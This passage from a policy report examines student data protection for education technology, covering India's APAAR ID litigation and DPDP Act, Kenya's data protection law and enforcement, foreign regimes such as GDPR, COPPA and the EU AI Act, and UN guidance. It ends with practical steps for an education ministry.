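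Joining records is also the scheme's purpose. NDTV's *CBSE Makes APAAR ID Mandatory* (2026) describes a lifelong academic identity that keeps records verified and transferable. A girl whose family moves from Odisha to Delhi could show her new school what she has passed without going back for a paper certificate. As with El Salvador's student number, using a different code for each student in each system would keep this benefit and reduce the risk, provided only the registry could match the codes.

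### The consent form in Odisha

The first ruling came from the High Court in Odisha, an eastern state. As Justice Sashikanta Mishra (2025) recounts in *Rohit Anand Das vs State Of Odisha*, a school in Bhubaneswar wrote to a kindergarten pupil's father on 28 December 2024, asking for a signed consent form and a copy of an Aadhaar card by 10 January. The form, drafted by the ministry, had no option to refuse. It said the child's name, address, date of birth, gender and photograph might be shared with various bodies involved in education, including "recruitment agencies". The father wrote to the principal to refuse, got no reply and went to court. He mainly wanted the form to include a way to refuse, and didn't oppose APAAR itself.

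The ministry answered that the scheme was entirely voluntary. Schools could enter "No" for consent in the national school database, and the form let parents withdraw consent at any time. The ministry also said it would not disclose the data to third parties, which seems to conflict with the form's naming of recruitment agencies. State officials, meanwhile, had told districts to bring the scheme to "saturation mode" and to hold special camps to enrol children in Aadhaar. The school said it had no authority to depart from the government's instructions.

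In his judgment of 12 December 2025, Mishra found that the form did not match the authorities' description of the scheme as voluntary. Because every authority had described it that way, he did not decide whether it was compulsory in practice. A right to withdraw does not protect a parent who never wanted to take part, because it begins only after she has consented. By then the school has a copy of the Aadhaar card, and other bodies may have the photograph. Mishra also relied on the Supreme Court's earlier Aadhaar judgment, which held that a child's right to education can't depend on having an Aadhaar card.

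The court's order was weaker than its reasoning. In paragraph 19 of the judgment, the judge directs the authorities "to consider" adding an option to refuse and to issue orders on the matter within two months. The father had also asked for tighter limits on third parties and for deletion on request, but the judge ordered neither.

### The Supreme Court's order

The parents of four students then challenged the whole scheme in the Supreme Court of India. Their children attend schools affiliated with the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national exam board under the education ministry. *Abhishek Baxi & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (2026) sets out their case that consent was "illusory". They said CBSE circulars of August 2025 made an APAAR number a condition of registering for board exams, and that schools had threatened to deny admission to children whose parents withheld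 Aadhaar details. Some schools had allegedly told parents that the schools could lose recognition or state funding if they missed enrolment targets. The parents also objected that the consent form did not clearly explain the purpose of the data, how long the authorities would keep them or who would receive them.

The evidence on whether students must have an APAAR number is mixed. A notice from CBSE (2025) required schools to have the number ready for every exam candidate. According to Careers360's *CBSE eases APAAR ID mandate for board exams 2026*, the board later let schools write "refused" in place of the number if they kept a copy of the parents' refusal. So a student could apparently register for the 2026 exams without APAAR if her school knew about this option and her parents were willing to refuse in writing.

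CBSE then hardened its position again. It found that fewer than half the students in its schools had numbers, and its governing body decided in December 2025 to make them mandatory for exam registration from the 2026–27 school year, as Chettri (2026) reports in *CBSE*. That same month, the High Court treated the scheme as voluntary, relying on the government's own statement.

On 20 July 2026 the Supreme Court closed the case with an order directing the authorities to implement paragraph 19 of the Odisha judgment throughout India. It called a refusal option "essential" to meaningful consent. It added that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 governs all APAAR data, even though the scheme has no statutory basis. The authorities may not share students' information with private companies or anyone else, except as the law allows and for authorised purposes.

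Paragraph 19 of the order only requires the authorities to consider amending the form, though SCC Online, a law reporting service, reads the order as a direction to amend it. An official could therefore argue that considering an amendment is enough to comply. That argument would be hard to defend before judges who have called the safeguard essential, but a parent might have to go back to court to defeat it.

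The Court did not rule on whether APAAR is constitutional, whether schools had coerced parents, or whether the Aadhaar link could stay. It left CBSE's circulars in place, although the judges remarked at the hearing that the circulars could not override the data protection law. It had not heard the government's side and left the authorities free to ask for clarification. Telangana Today quotes Chief Justice Surya Kant as calling the scheme "a welcome step" that would help officials keep accurate records and monitor teacher–student ratios. Monitoring ratios requires only a head count, so it is a poor reason to give each student a lifelong number, and helping students who change schools is a better one.

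### Forms and exam registration since July

A search found no amended national consent form by early December 2026. CBSE's online list of notices (2026), which runs to 6 November, has no titles mentioning APAAR or a new form. This is weak evidence that no form exists, because a circular about exam registration could contain new instructions, and the ministry could have issued a form itself.

CBSE may have relaxed its demand for students' APAAR numbers. Free Press Journal's *CBSE Board Exams 2027* (2026) lists the details that the board told schools to prepare in September 2026, and the list omits APAAR, which was on the previous year's list. But Dasgupta's *CBSE LOC 2026-27 Last Date* (2026), a guide updated on 2 November, still tells schools to have each student's number ready. Parts of that guide look out of date, since it gives 2024 as the year that students taking Class 12 exams in 2027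 should have passed Class 10, which is a year too early.

A parent who objects this school year can therefore cite the Supreme Court but may still receive the old form. Her best protection is to submit a dated letter of refusal and keep a copy. A parent who can't read the form will find this letter hard to write.

### What the 2023 Act requires for children

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act puts most duties on the controller, which it calls a data fiduciary. Economic Laws Practice's *Processing of children's personal data under the DPDP Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists three extra duties for anyone under 18:

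- Obtain verifiable consent from a parent or guardian before using the child's data.
- Do not track children, monitor their behaviour or direct targeted advertising at them.
- Do not use their data in a way that harms their well-being.

A parent's consent does not lift the tracking ban, because the duty to obtain consent is separate from the duty not to track. Taken literally, the ban would outlaw most adaptive software for schoolchildren, which has to monitor a child's behaviour to update a learner model and choose her next exercise. The Act doesn't define tracking or behavioural monitoring, so a supplier might argue that marking sums is neither, but few would want to base a business on that argument.

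The government addressed the problem in the Rules it issued under the Act in November 2025. Their Fourth Schedule conditionally exempts educational institutions from both the parental consent duty and the tracking ban. The version of the schedule on *DPDP Rules 2025*, lawyer Prashant Mali's reference site, seems to be the earlier draft. It allows an institution to track children only "for the educational activities of such institution" or for the safety of enrolled children. Economic Laws Practice describes the same conditions in the final Rules.

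Those conditions mention tracking and behavioural monitoring but not advertising, so a school that sold adverts aimed at its pupils would apparently still break the law. The duty not to harm a child's well-being also remains. A separate exemption covers the use of a child's data where it is needed to provide her with state benefits or services.

The ordinary consent rules would also require a better form than APAAR's. Khaitan & Co's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that a notice must stand apart from other terms, itemise the data and say what they will be used for. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

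Under the Rules, controllers must keep personal data and logs for at least a year, even after a user closes her account, for purposes such as national security and other legal duties. A family that asks an AI tutoring platform to erase a child's messages may therefore have to wait. Large shopping, social media and gaming companies may keep an inactive user's data for only three years, but the Rules set no such limit for learning platforms.

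### Duties in force in December 2026

The government published a timetable with the Rules, and Khaitan & Co set out its stages. On that timetable, most of the protection still lies ahead:

| Part of the law | Start date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, and the creation of the Data Protection Board, the new regulator | 13 November 2025 | In force |
| Registration of consent managers, which run platforms where people give and withdraw consent | 13 November 2026 | In force |
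| Notices, consent, parental verification and the ban on tracking children | 13 May 2027 | Not in force |
| Security and breach-reporting duties, and the Board's remaining powers | 13 May 2027 | Not in force |

This leaves a gap in the Supreme Court's reasoning. The Court called worries about misuse of APAAR data "misconceived" because the Act would govern the scheme, but the relevant provisions were ten months from taking effect. Mishra's judgment had noted that the consent section was not yet in force, but the Supreme Court's order doesn't mention this. A parent could argue that the order already binds the authorities, since it says they "shall obviously ensure scrupulous compliance". She would have to do so in court because the Board can't yet enforce the main duties.

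The delay also benefits suppliers that collect data early. Under the Act, controllers must send a notice about data collected before the duties begin, but they need not seek fresh consent. Economic Laws Practice notes that the section on children doesn't make clear whether parents must give verified consent for these older records. If that consent isn't required, a company that signs up a million children this winter may keep their answers after sending their parents one notice.

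### Breach reports and penalties

From May 2027, a controller that discovers a breach must tell the Data Protection Board without delay and send a detailed report within 72 hours, unless the Board allows longer. The report must cover how the breach happened, what the controller has done to limit the harm, any findings about who was responsible, and what the controller has told the people affected.

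The supplier must also tell those people without delay, through their account or registered contact details, though Khaitan & Co notes that the Rules set no deadline in hours. Had these Rules applied in 2023, whoever controlled DIKSHA's exposed records would have had to notify the students in them.

Until then, a narrower duty applies. Since 2022, CERT-In, the government's computer security agency, has required companies and public bodies to report data leaks to it within six hours. These reports help the agency respond, but the rule doesn't require anyone to warn affected families.

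Violating the special duties on children carries a fine of up to ₹200 crore (2 billion rupees), or about $22 million by Economic Laws Practice's conversion. The Act's schedule of penalties sets the same maximum for failing to report a data breach, and ₹250 crore for failing to take reasonable security measures. A fine that size would frighten a start-up but matter less to a ministry, because penalties go into the central government's general fund.

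None of that money goes to the students. The older Information Technology Act lets people claim compensation from companies that negligently handle certain sensitive data, but that provision will lapse when the new duties begin. The 2023 Act has no compensation scheme to replace it. A student with a complaint must first go to the controller, which has up to 90 days to resolve it, and then to the Board, which will work online. It is unclear whether the student or her parent holds the right to complain, which could matter to a seventeen-year-old who wants messages about her father deleted.

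### One maths app in three situations

Suppose a girl of fourteen uses an adaptive maths app after the main duties have come into force.

If a government school buys the app, the school or its education department is probably the controller, with the supplier as its processor. The exemption fits well because the school is an educational institution and the tracking serves its own teaching. The exemption for publicly funded services may also apply. The school therefore doesn't need verified consent from the student's parents, who may have no right under the Act to refuse the app. The supplier could not easily rely on the school's exemption for its own purposes, such as building a product for other customers.

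A coaching company that sells the app to families is harder to classify. The Rules define an educational institution as an institution of learning that imparts education, including vocational education. A company with classrooms, teachers and a timetable could reasonably claim to be one. It could then track a student's mistakes to teach her. The exemption shouldn't cover using the same record to work out which parents are anxious enough to buy a more expensive course, because that is selling rather than an educational activity. The sales team and the tutors may use the same dashboard, so a regulator would have to inspect the company's internal practices to tell the two uses apart.

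When a student downloads the app herself, without a school's involvement, the supplier is the data controller. Khaitan & Co considers it unsettled whether an education technology company counts as an educational institution. If it doesn't, the supplier needs a parent's verified consent before opening her account, and it may not track her even with that consent. It could offer her a fixed set of exercises but could not use her performance to choose among them. If the government finds that a supplier handles children's data in a verifiably safe way, it can relax both rules for that supplier for children above a certain age. Without such a decision, a learner model that is lawful when used through a school could be unlawful when a student uses the app on her own.

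That result depends on the supplier knowing that she is fourteen, which it won't if she types in her mother's birth date.

### Whether the exemption is too broad

Devprakash (2025) argues in *Children's Data* that the schedule should have exempted specific tasks instead of whole sectors. In this view, an app with adverts could plausibly call itself an education service and keep analysing children's behaviour for profit. Large companies could pay lawyers to make that case. Small schools and charities, unsure what the rules allow, might collect needless data to be safe or stop collecting data they need.

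The wording is narrower than this suggests. The conditions for schools do not permit advertising, and tracking must serve the institution's educational activities, so analysing children's behaviour for profit would not qualify even if the company counted as an institution. Devprakash also reads the schedule as covering outside firms that schools engage, but the only such firms it lists are those that transport pupils. A software supplier acting purely on a school's instructions still benefits indirectly.

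But the criticism is right that companies decide for themselves whether they are exempt. A company can classify itself as an educational institution and start tracking, and nobody will check the claim until the Board investigates. Khaitan & Co's doubt about whether education technology companies qualify shows that the definition gives the Board little guidance. Devprakash proposes a public register of organisations that claim an exemption, each of which would have to justify its claim. The register would cost little, and parents could use it to look up their child's app.

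Devprakash accepts that India needed some exemption, because it lacks a reliable way to verify ages and parents nationwide. If a village school with 400 pupils had to verify 400 parents before anyone could open a maths exercise, the pupils with the least-connected parents would start last, or not at all. The exemption avoids this, but it also removes the point at which a parent could refuse. The clause for publicly funded services might even free APAAR from the Act's parental consent duty. The option to refuse, which the Supreme Court endorsed, would then depend on the Court's order and the constitutional right to privacy.

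A narrower rule could treat the two problems separately. Schools could track pupils for teaching without verifying every parent, but they would have to send home a plain notice, accept objections on paper, and give ordinary exercises to any child whose parents object. Teachers would have some photocopying to do, but the process would work for families without a phone.

### Parents without documents or digital skills

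Once the supplier knows that a user is a child, it has to check that the person presenting as her parent is an identifiable adult. It can use reliable identity and age details it already holds, details the adult chooses to provide, or a virtual token. A token is a digital confirmation from an authorised service, such as the operator of a digital document locker, that is used in place of the identity document. This option reveals the least because the supplier doesn't need to store a copy of anyone's Aadhaar card.

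The check confirms that the person consenting is an adult, but Khaitan & Co notes that the Rules do not require a supplier to confirm that the adult is related to the child. A grown-up cousin could pass, and so could a coaching agent who signs up all the children on a street. Proving kinship would mean collecting birth certificates, which would create a more sensitive set of records and exclude more families. The Rules' approach is defensible, but it gives weak assurance that a parent knows about the app.

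Each route depends on something a poor family may not have. A mother who has never had an online account has no identity details on file with the supplier. If her card misspells her name, the details she gives may not match. To obtain a token, she needs a locker account and probably a working phone to receive a one-time code. She may hand the phone to her daughter, who reads the notice, enters the code and in effect consents for herself. Or she may go to an internet café, where the owner sees her documents and makes the choice for her. In either case, the supplier's records would appear to show valid consent from the mother.

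The duty to verify has not yet taken effect, so the number of parents it will exclude is unknown. Officials might respond as they did in Odisha, where the state held Aadhaar enrolment camps for people with missing documents. Families could then end up enrolling in the national identity system to gain control over the data a maths app holds.

Parental consent is simpler to get for apps that schools choose themselves. A school usually has the parents' details from enrolment, and a teacher may know them by sight. The teacher could read the notice aloud in the family's language, record a yes or a no, and tell the supplier only the answer. The Rules let a controller use reliable details it already holds, so a school acting as controller could probably verify parents this way. This doesn't help children who download an app at home or have left school.

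## Kenya's data protection law, foreign rules and United Nations guidance

Kenya requires a parent's consent before anyone uses a child's personal data and, unlike India, makes no exception for schools. The *Data Protection Act* (2019), in Kenya Law's official online text, applies to any organisation that processes the data of people located in Kenya, even if it has no office there. A girl in Kisumu who uses a maths tutor run from California or Estonia therefore has the same legal rights as one who uses a Nairobi company's app. Those rights are much harder to enforce against a foreign company, so it matters whether the law in the supplier's home country also protects her.

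### Consent, best interests and new purposes

Section 33 of the Act allows the use of data about anyone under 18 only if a parent or guardian consents and the use protects and advances the child's rights and best interests. If a tutor sold students' wrong answers to a coaching company, the parents' consent alone would probably not make the sale lawful.

The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), Kenya's regulator, requires parental consent even when a school has another legal ground for using the data, such as a public duty. In its guidance on children's data, the ODPC says that consent then serves mainly to notify parents, who may have no right to withdraw it. Yet the same guidance forbids any "illusion of choice" and any bad consequences for parents who decline. Parents who can refuse at first but can't withdraw consent later have only a limited choice. A ministry could avoid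 this problem by letting parents withdraw at any time.

Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022) add rules on consent that would have helped the parents in Odisha. Consent doesn't count as free if it is a non-negotiable part of the terms, if refusing leaves the person worse off, or if one signature covers several purposes. The notice may be a voice recording or a video, so a school could send it to a parent who can't read. A supplier must ask for consent again before using the data for an incompatible purpose, which would probably include training a general chatbot on a child's maths conversations.

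The ODPC's guidance also gives the example of an online learning platform that collects less data by using a unique identifier instead of a child's full name. But the guidance's model of a well-run learning app, the fictional Qusoma, collects each child's name.

### Decisions made by software

Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are made by software alone. This probably covers keeping a student out of an exam class because of a low mastery estimate, but hardly the choice of her next fractions exercise.

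Suppliers can easily get around this right in two ways. The regulations define an automated decision as one made without any human involvement, so having a teacher click "approve" on every recommendation may be enough to escape the rule. Consent also lifts the ban. Even then, a supplier that lets software decide must tell the family in writing, and the family can ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that doesn't rely on software alone. The supplier must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved", which is much easier with the four-number learner model described earlier than with a neural network.

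### Impact assessments

A data protection impact assessment is a written study that an organisation completes before using personal data. It describes what the system will do, whether the data are necessary, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how the organisation will reduce those risks. Kenya's regulations class all processing of children's data as high-risk, so every learning platform for schoolchildren needs an assessment. The regulations include a free template with questions such as whether the organisation could achieve the same outcome without personal data.

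The organisation must submit its report 60 days before it starts. If the regulator doesn't respond within 60 days, the report counts as approved and the organisation may go ahead. This prevents a slow regulator from blocking a useful tool, but a report may be approved only because nobody had time to read it.

Few organisations seem to file an assessment. The ODPC reviewed 76 from all sectors in the year to June 2025, according to its annual report, published in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. Kenya has tens of thousands of schools. Some may share a supplier's assessment, but most probably use software that nobody has assessed.

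### Sending a student's messages abroad

A supplier may send personal data out of Kenya if it gives the Commissioner proof of appropriate safeguards, or if the transfer is necessary for a reason such as performing a contract. Sensitive data also require consent. The Act's definition of sensitive data includes health and family details, so it would cover a student's remark that her mother is ill. If an AI tutor forwards every message to an American model provider, the supplier can't know in advance which messages will contain such remarks, so it would have to get consent for all messages or filter out the remarks before the messages leave Kenya.

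The regulations deem a country safe for data transfers if it has ratified the African Union's data protection treaty, the Malabo Convention, or has a reciprocal agreement with Kenya. The United States isn't eligible to join the convention, so an American supplier would normally rely on a contract or on binding rules within its corporate group. Kenya has not yet ratified the convention. ODPC's *Data Bulletin* (2026) describes a consultation on new transfer guidance that still needed approval.

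Organisations that offer basic education must also process the data on a server in Kenya or keep at least one copy there. Keeping a local copy creates another copy that could be stolen. It isn't clear whether a foreign homework app "offers" basic education in this sense.

### Which breaches families hear about

A controller must report a breach to the Commissioner within 72 hours if there is a real risk of harm, and must tell the people affected within a reasonable time. The regulations list the data that automatically create such a risk when they leak with someone's full name or identification number. The list includes bank details, certain diagnoses and information about child abuse, but not a student's school or test scores.

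A data exposure like DIKSHA's might therefore go unreported in Kenya, because the supplier could argue that names, schools and marks aren't on the list and that nobody faces a real risk. The Cabinet Secretary, who makes the regulations, could close this gap by adding children's school records to the list, which already covers a conversation in which a named student describes violence at home.

### The Roma School penalty

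In September 2023 the ODPC fined Roma School, in Uthiru near Nairobi, 4.55 million shillings (about $31,000 at the time) for posting pupils' pictures without their parents' consent. The regulator called it the first and highest penalty against an educational institution, as quoted in Education News' *Roma School fined Ksh4.5M for posting minors' pictures without consent*. It was the largest of three fines announced together, which totalled 9.375 million shillings, according to IAPP (2023), a privacy professionals' association. *Data protection compliance in Kenya* (2023), a note by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports that the fine was just short of the 5 million shilling maximum.

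The school went to court, arguing that the regulator had not properly served the earlier notice ordering it to comply. The High Court ruled in April 2024 that electronic service was valid and upheld the penalty, according to a case summary by MZIZI Africa.

For an "undertaking", the Act caps fines at 5 million shillings or 1% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. If Roma School counts as an undertaking, its fine of 4.55 million shillings would be within the cap only if its turnover that year was at least 455 million shillings, or about $3 million.

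The "whichever is lower" rule also makes the cap far too weak for large foreign suppliers. A multinational with billions in revenue can be fined at most 5 million shillings, about $39,000 at recent exchange rates. European law uses the higher of its two figures.

Compensation could cost a large supplier more than a fine because the Act sets no limit on it. Anyone who suffers damage, including distress, can claim compensation from the controller. If a regulator or court awarded 20,000 shillings each to 10,000 students, the total would be 200 million shillings, 40 times the maximum fine. allAfrica's *ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants* (2026) reports 184 compensation orders from 9,061 complaints, about one in fifty. A parent can complain orally, and the regulator has 90 days to conclude the complaint.

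### Later school cases

The regulator has continued to act against schools. It fined Nova Pioneer 950,000 shillings for using a child's image on billboards without consent, and the school faced another complaint about a pupil the following year, according to Nairobi Law Monthly. Friends School Kaveye Girls received an enforcement notice but no fine after a deputy head filmed a student being punished and the video spread online.

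A search found no penalty against a learning platform. The ODPC relies heavily on complaints, and a parent may notice their child's photo on a billboard but has no way to see an AI tutor sending the child's messages to a model provider. The ODPC can also investigate on its own initiative, and it would learn more by investigating one widely used learning app each year than by waiting for parents to notice a problem.

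### Staff, money and foreign companies

In 2021 the ODPC had 10 employees and approval to employ 92, The Standard reported. It hired 12 people in the 2024–25 financial year and trained 73 staff on computer policy at one event, so it now has at least several dozen employees. Its budget that year was 860.3 million shillings (about $6.7 million) to cover its work in every sector of the economy.

With that money, the regulator handled 2,071 complaints and resolved 1,988. It issued 101 formal determinations, so most complaints ended without one. The number of penalty notices is uncertain because the annual report gives seven in its text and 20 in a table. The report also lists losing staff to industry as a risk. The regulator's plan for 2025 to 2029 would cost 12.64 billion shillings, according to Kenya News Agency (2025). That is about 2.5 billion a year, nearly three times its 2024–25 budget.

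Hiring alone won't solve the problem of foreign suppliers. Immaculate Kassait, the outgoing Data Commissioner, called some negotiations with multinational technology companies "lopsided" because Kenya depends on infrastructure abroad. In allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026), she says the legal reforms that would help her office pursue cases across borders are unfinished. Until those reforms pass, a company with no staff or assets in Kenya can probably ignore a fine.

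Kassait's single six-year term has ended. Parliament has approved Lydia Chelagat Sitienei as her successor, according to Capital FM's *Parliament Approves Lydia Sitieinei's Appointment As Data Commissioner* (2026). The president nominates the commissioner from three candidates chosen by the Public Service Commission, which gives the office somewhat more independence than El Salvador's cybersecurity agency.

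### Nigeria and South Africa

Nigeria's Data Protection Act 2023 also covers foreign suppliers that process the data of people in the country, but it waives parental consent when data is processed for education under a professional who owes a duty of confidentiality. For the most important data controllers, the maximum fine is 10 million naira or 2% of annual revenue, whichever is greater. In 2025 the regulator fined the broadcaster MultiChoice 766 million naira. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act generally requires a parent's consent, but it applies to a company based abroad only if the company uses equipment or other means inside the country. In December 2024 the South African regulator fined the Department of Basic Education 5 million rand over the publication of school-leaving results in newspapers, which identified students by exam number rather than name. The High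 Court later sided with the department. None of the best-known cases in either country concerns a learning platform.

### When European and American law protects the same student

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company handles data in connection with the activities of an office or other establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are and wherever the student lives. An Estonian company must therefore give the girl in Kisumu the same protection as a girl in Tallinn, and her parents can complain to Estonia's regulator.

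The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American company with European customers must follow the regulation for those customers, but not for a student in Kenya. Renting server space in Ireland doesn't change this, though the Irish hosting company would have its own duties, such as keeping the data secure.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA) applies to commercial services directed at children under 13 and to those whose operators know they are collecting data from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, advises businesses that American services must also comply when they collect information from children abroad.

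The FTC amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need separate parental consent to share a child's data with third parties, unless the service can't work without sharing it. The FTC said that sharing data to train AI doesn't qualify for that exception. Companies also can't keep children's data indefinitely and must have a written retention policy.

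These rights are useful, but a Kenyan parent can't sue under COPPA. She can report the company to the FTC, which may not act. COPPA's protection also ends when the child turns 13, although the FTC can still pursue an American company that deceives older users abroad.

| Who runs the tutor | Kenyan Act | GDPR | COPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Nairobi | Yes | No | No |
| Company in Estonia | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
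| American company with a children's service, student aged 12 | Yes | Only if an EU office is involved in handling her data | Yes |
| The same company, student aged 14 | Yes | Only if an EU office is involved in handling her data | No |
| American non-profit, student aged 12 | Yes | Only if an EU office is involved in handling her data | Usually not |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the data they use. Its high-risk category includes any system that decides admissions, assesses what level of education someone should receive, monitors students for cheating or evaluates learning outcomes, including when the results "steer the learning process". Adaptive software fits that last description well. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee the system.

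These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that spring to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI that infers students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The EU AI Act covers systems that suppliers put on the EU market and systems whose output is used in the EU. It gives students in Kenya no rights, but they may benefit indirectly if a supplier sells the same product everywhere, because the supplier has little reason to remove safeguards it has already built. Kenya's education ministry could also email the supplier to ask for the technical documentation it prepares for the EU.

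### What United Nations guidance adds

Kenya has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. General Comment 25 (2021), written by the UN committee that monitors the convention, explains how the convention applies online. The comment isn't binding in the way the convention is, but the committee can question governments about it when reviewing their records.

The committee asks for more than Kenyan law does. It calls on states to outlaw "the profiling or targeting of children of any age for commercial purposes", whereas Kenya's specific ban covers profiling for direct marketing. It also wants companies to carry out child rights impact assessments and "disclose them to the public", while publication is optional in Kenya. Finally, it asks adults to give weight to children's own views as they mature, but the Kenyan Act leaves it to parents to exercise children's data rights.

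UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children*, updated in December 2025, sets ten requirements for governments and companies. One is to "protect children's data and privacy", and others cover safety, fairness and transparency. Almost any supplier could claim to meet requirements this broad, so a ministry would need to turn them into yes-or-no questions.

UNESCO's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) recommends that governments require data privacy protection and set a minimum age of 13 for independent conversations with generative AI. This limit would affect tutors like Rori, which teaches upper primary pupils, unless conversations supervised by a teacher don't count as independent.

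### Whether guidance changes what suppliers do

The best evidence concerns rules backed by penalties. In *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024), Steve Wood, a former deputy head of Britain's data protection regulator, counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had made to children's safety and privacy since 2017. The number peaked in 2021, when Britain's code on children's data took full effect. The timing suggests that the code had an effect, though several governments were putting pressure on the companies. The American and Indian privacy policies compared earlier also suggest that legal rules have an effect, since suppliers did best on the subjects the law specifically covers.

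Evidence that purely voluntary guidance works is much weaker. Kenya's regulator published eight guidance notes in 2024–25 but trained only 1,635 of a planned 2,000 people who handle data, and it blamed the shortfall on low uptake. Nova Pioneer faced a second complaint even after being fined. UN guidance probably has the most effect when a ministry copies its requirements into a contract that a supplier has to sign.

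### A procedure for a ministry with few staff

A ministry with two or three officials to spare could take the following steps, in this order. Each makes the next one easier.

1. Collect less. List everything the tutor records and cross out whatever the lessons don't need. Replace names with codes that only the school can match to students. This takes a meeting and a spreadsheet, and data that nobody collects need no protection later.
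2. Assess the impact. Fill in Kenya's template once for each product, not once for each school, and publish the result. The work takes a few days if the supplier answers promptly. A supplier that can't say where students' messages go has already failed.
3. Fix the contract terms. Kenya's regulations require a processor's contract to cover the purpose and duration of the work, security, inspection, and the deletion or return of data at the end. The processor also needs permission to use subcontractors. Add a ban on advertising and on training models with students' data, as Microsoft accepted in the United States. A lawyer can write this once for every supplier.
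4. Test the app. Create invented students, use the tutor on a cheap phone and record which companies receive data, with the free methods of the 2021 audit. A university computing department might help to interpret the results. Then use the contract's inspection right to check the supplier's servers, which costs more.
5. Provide a way to refuse. Explain the tutor to parents in their own language, by voice message if necessary, and accept a spoken "no". Give children whose parents refuse ordinary exercises on the same topic. This step costs the most teacher time, especially in a class of sixty.
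6. Plan for breaches and deletion. Name one official whom the supplier must call, and keep a separate list of school contacts in case the platform is down. Then ask the supplier to delete one of the invented students and show that the record has gone from its own systems and its subcontractors'.

A ministry with only a week should list the data, write the contract and run the deletion test. These steps need few resources, and together they limit what data a supplier holds, how it may use them and how long it keeps them. A way to refuse is harder to provide, but without one, parental consent means little.

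### Whether strict rules keep useful tools out of poor schools

A small charity that wanted to offer a free maths tutor to 40 Kenyan schools would have to register with the regulator, assess the privacy impact, wait up to 60 days (most of a school term), obtain consent from several thousand parents and perhaps pay for a server in Kenya. A large American company can hire a law firm to handle this, but the charity may choose another country instead. If the tutor works as well as the adaptive software in Andhra Pradesh, the Kenyan children would then lose a great deal of learning to avoid a privacy harm that might never occur.

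Some evidence supports this worry. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the European regulation took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. They studied apps in general rather than learning software specifically, and didn't put a value on the privacy that users gained. Kenya's regulator has seen a smaller version of the problem, missing its audit target partly because some private organisations couldn't afford the accredited auditors.

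Most of the protection comes from steps that cost a small supplier little, such as leaving out advertising code, replacing names with codes and deleting old chats. Some of these steps save it money. The higher costs come from paperwork that every school and supplier repeats separately, and a ministry can do much of it once for all of them. One published assessment and one standard contract would let the charity start in 40 schools with little more work than in one.

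The regulator could also match its demands to the risk. The Act already lets it consider the available technology and the possible harm when it decides how suppliers must check ages and obtain consent. A tutor that stores right and wrong answers under a code could obtain consent with a form that the teacher explains at a parents' meeting. One that invites children to talk about their feelings and sends the conversations abroad should have to do more. The local server rule is the best one to relax, because an inspection clause and a tested deletion process would protect students more than a second copy of their records.
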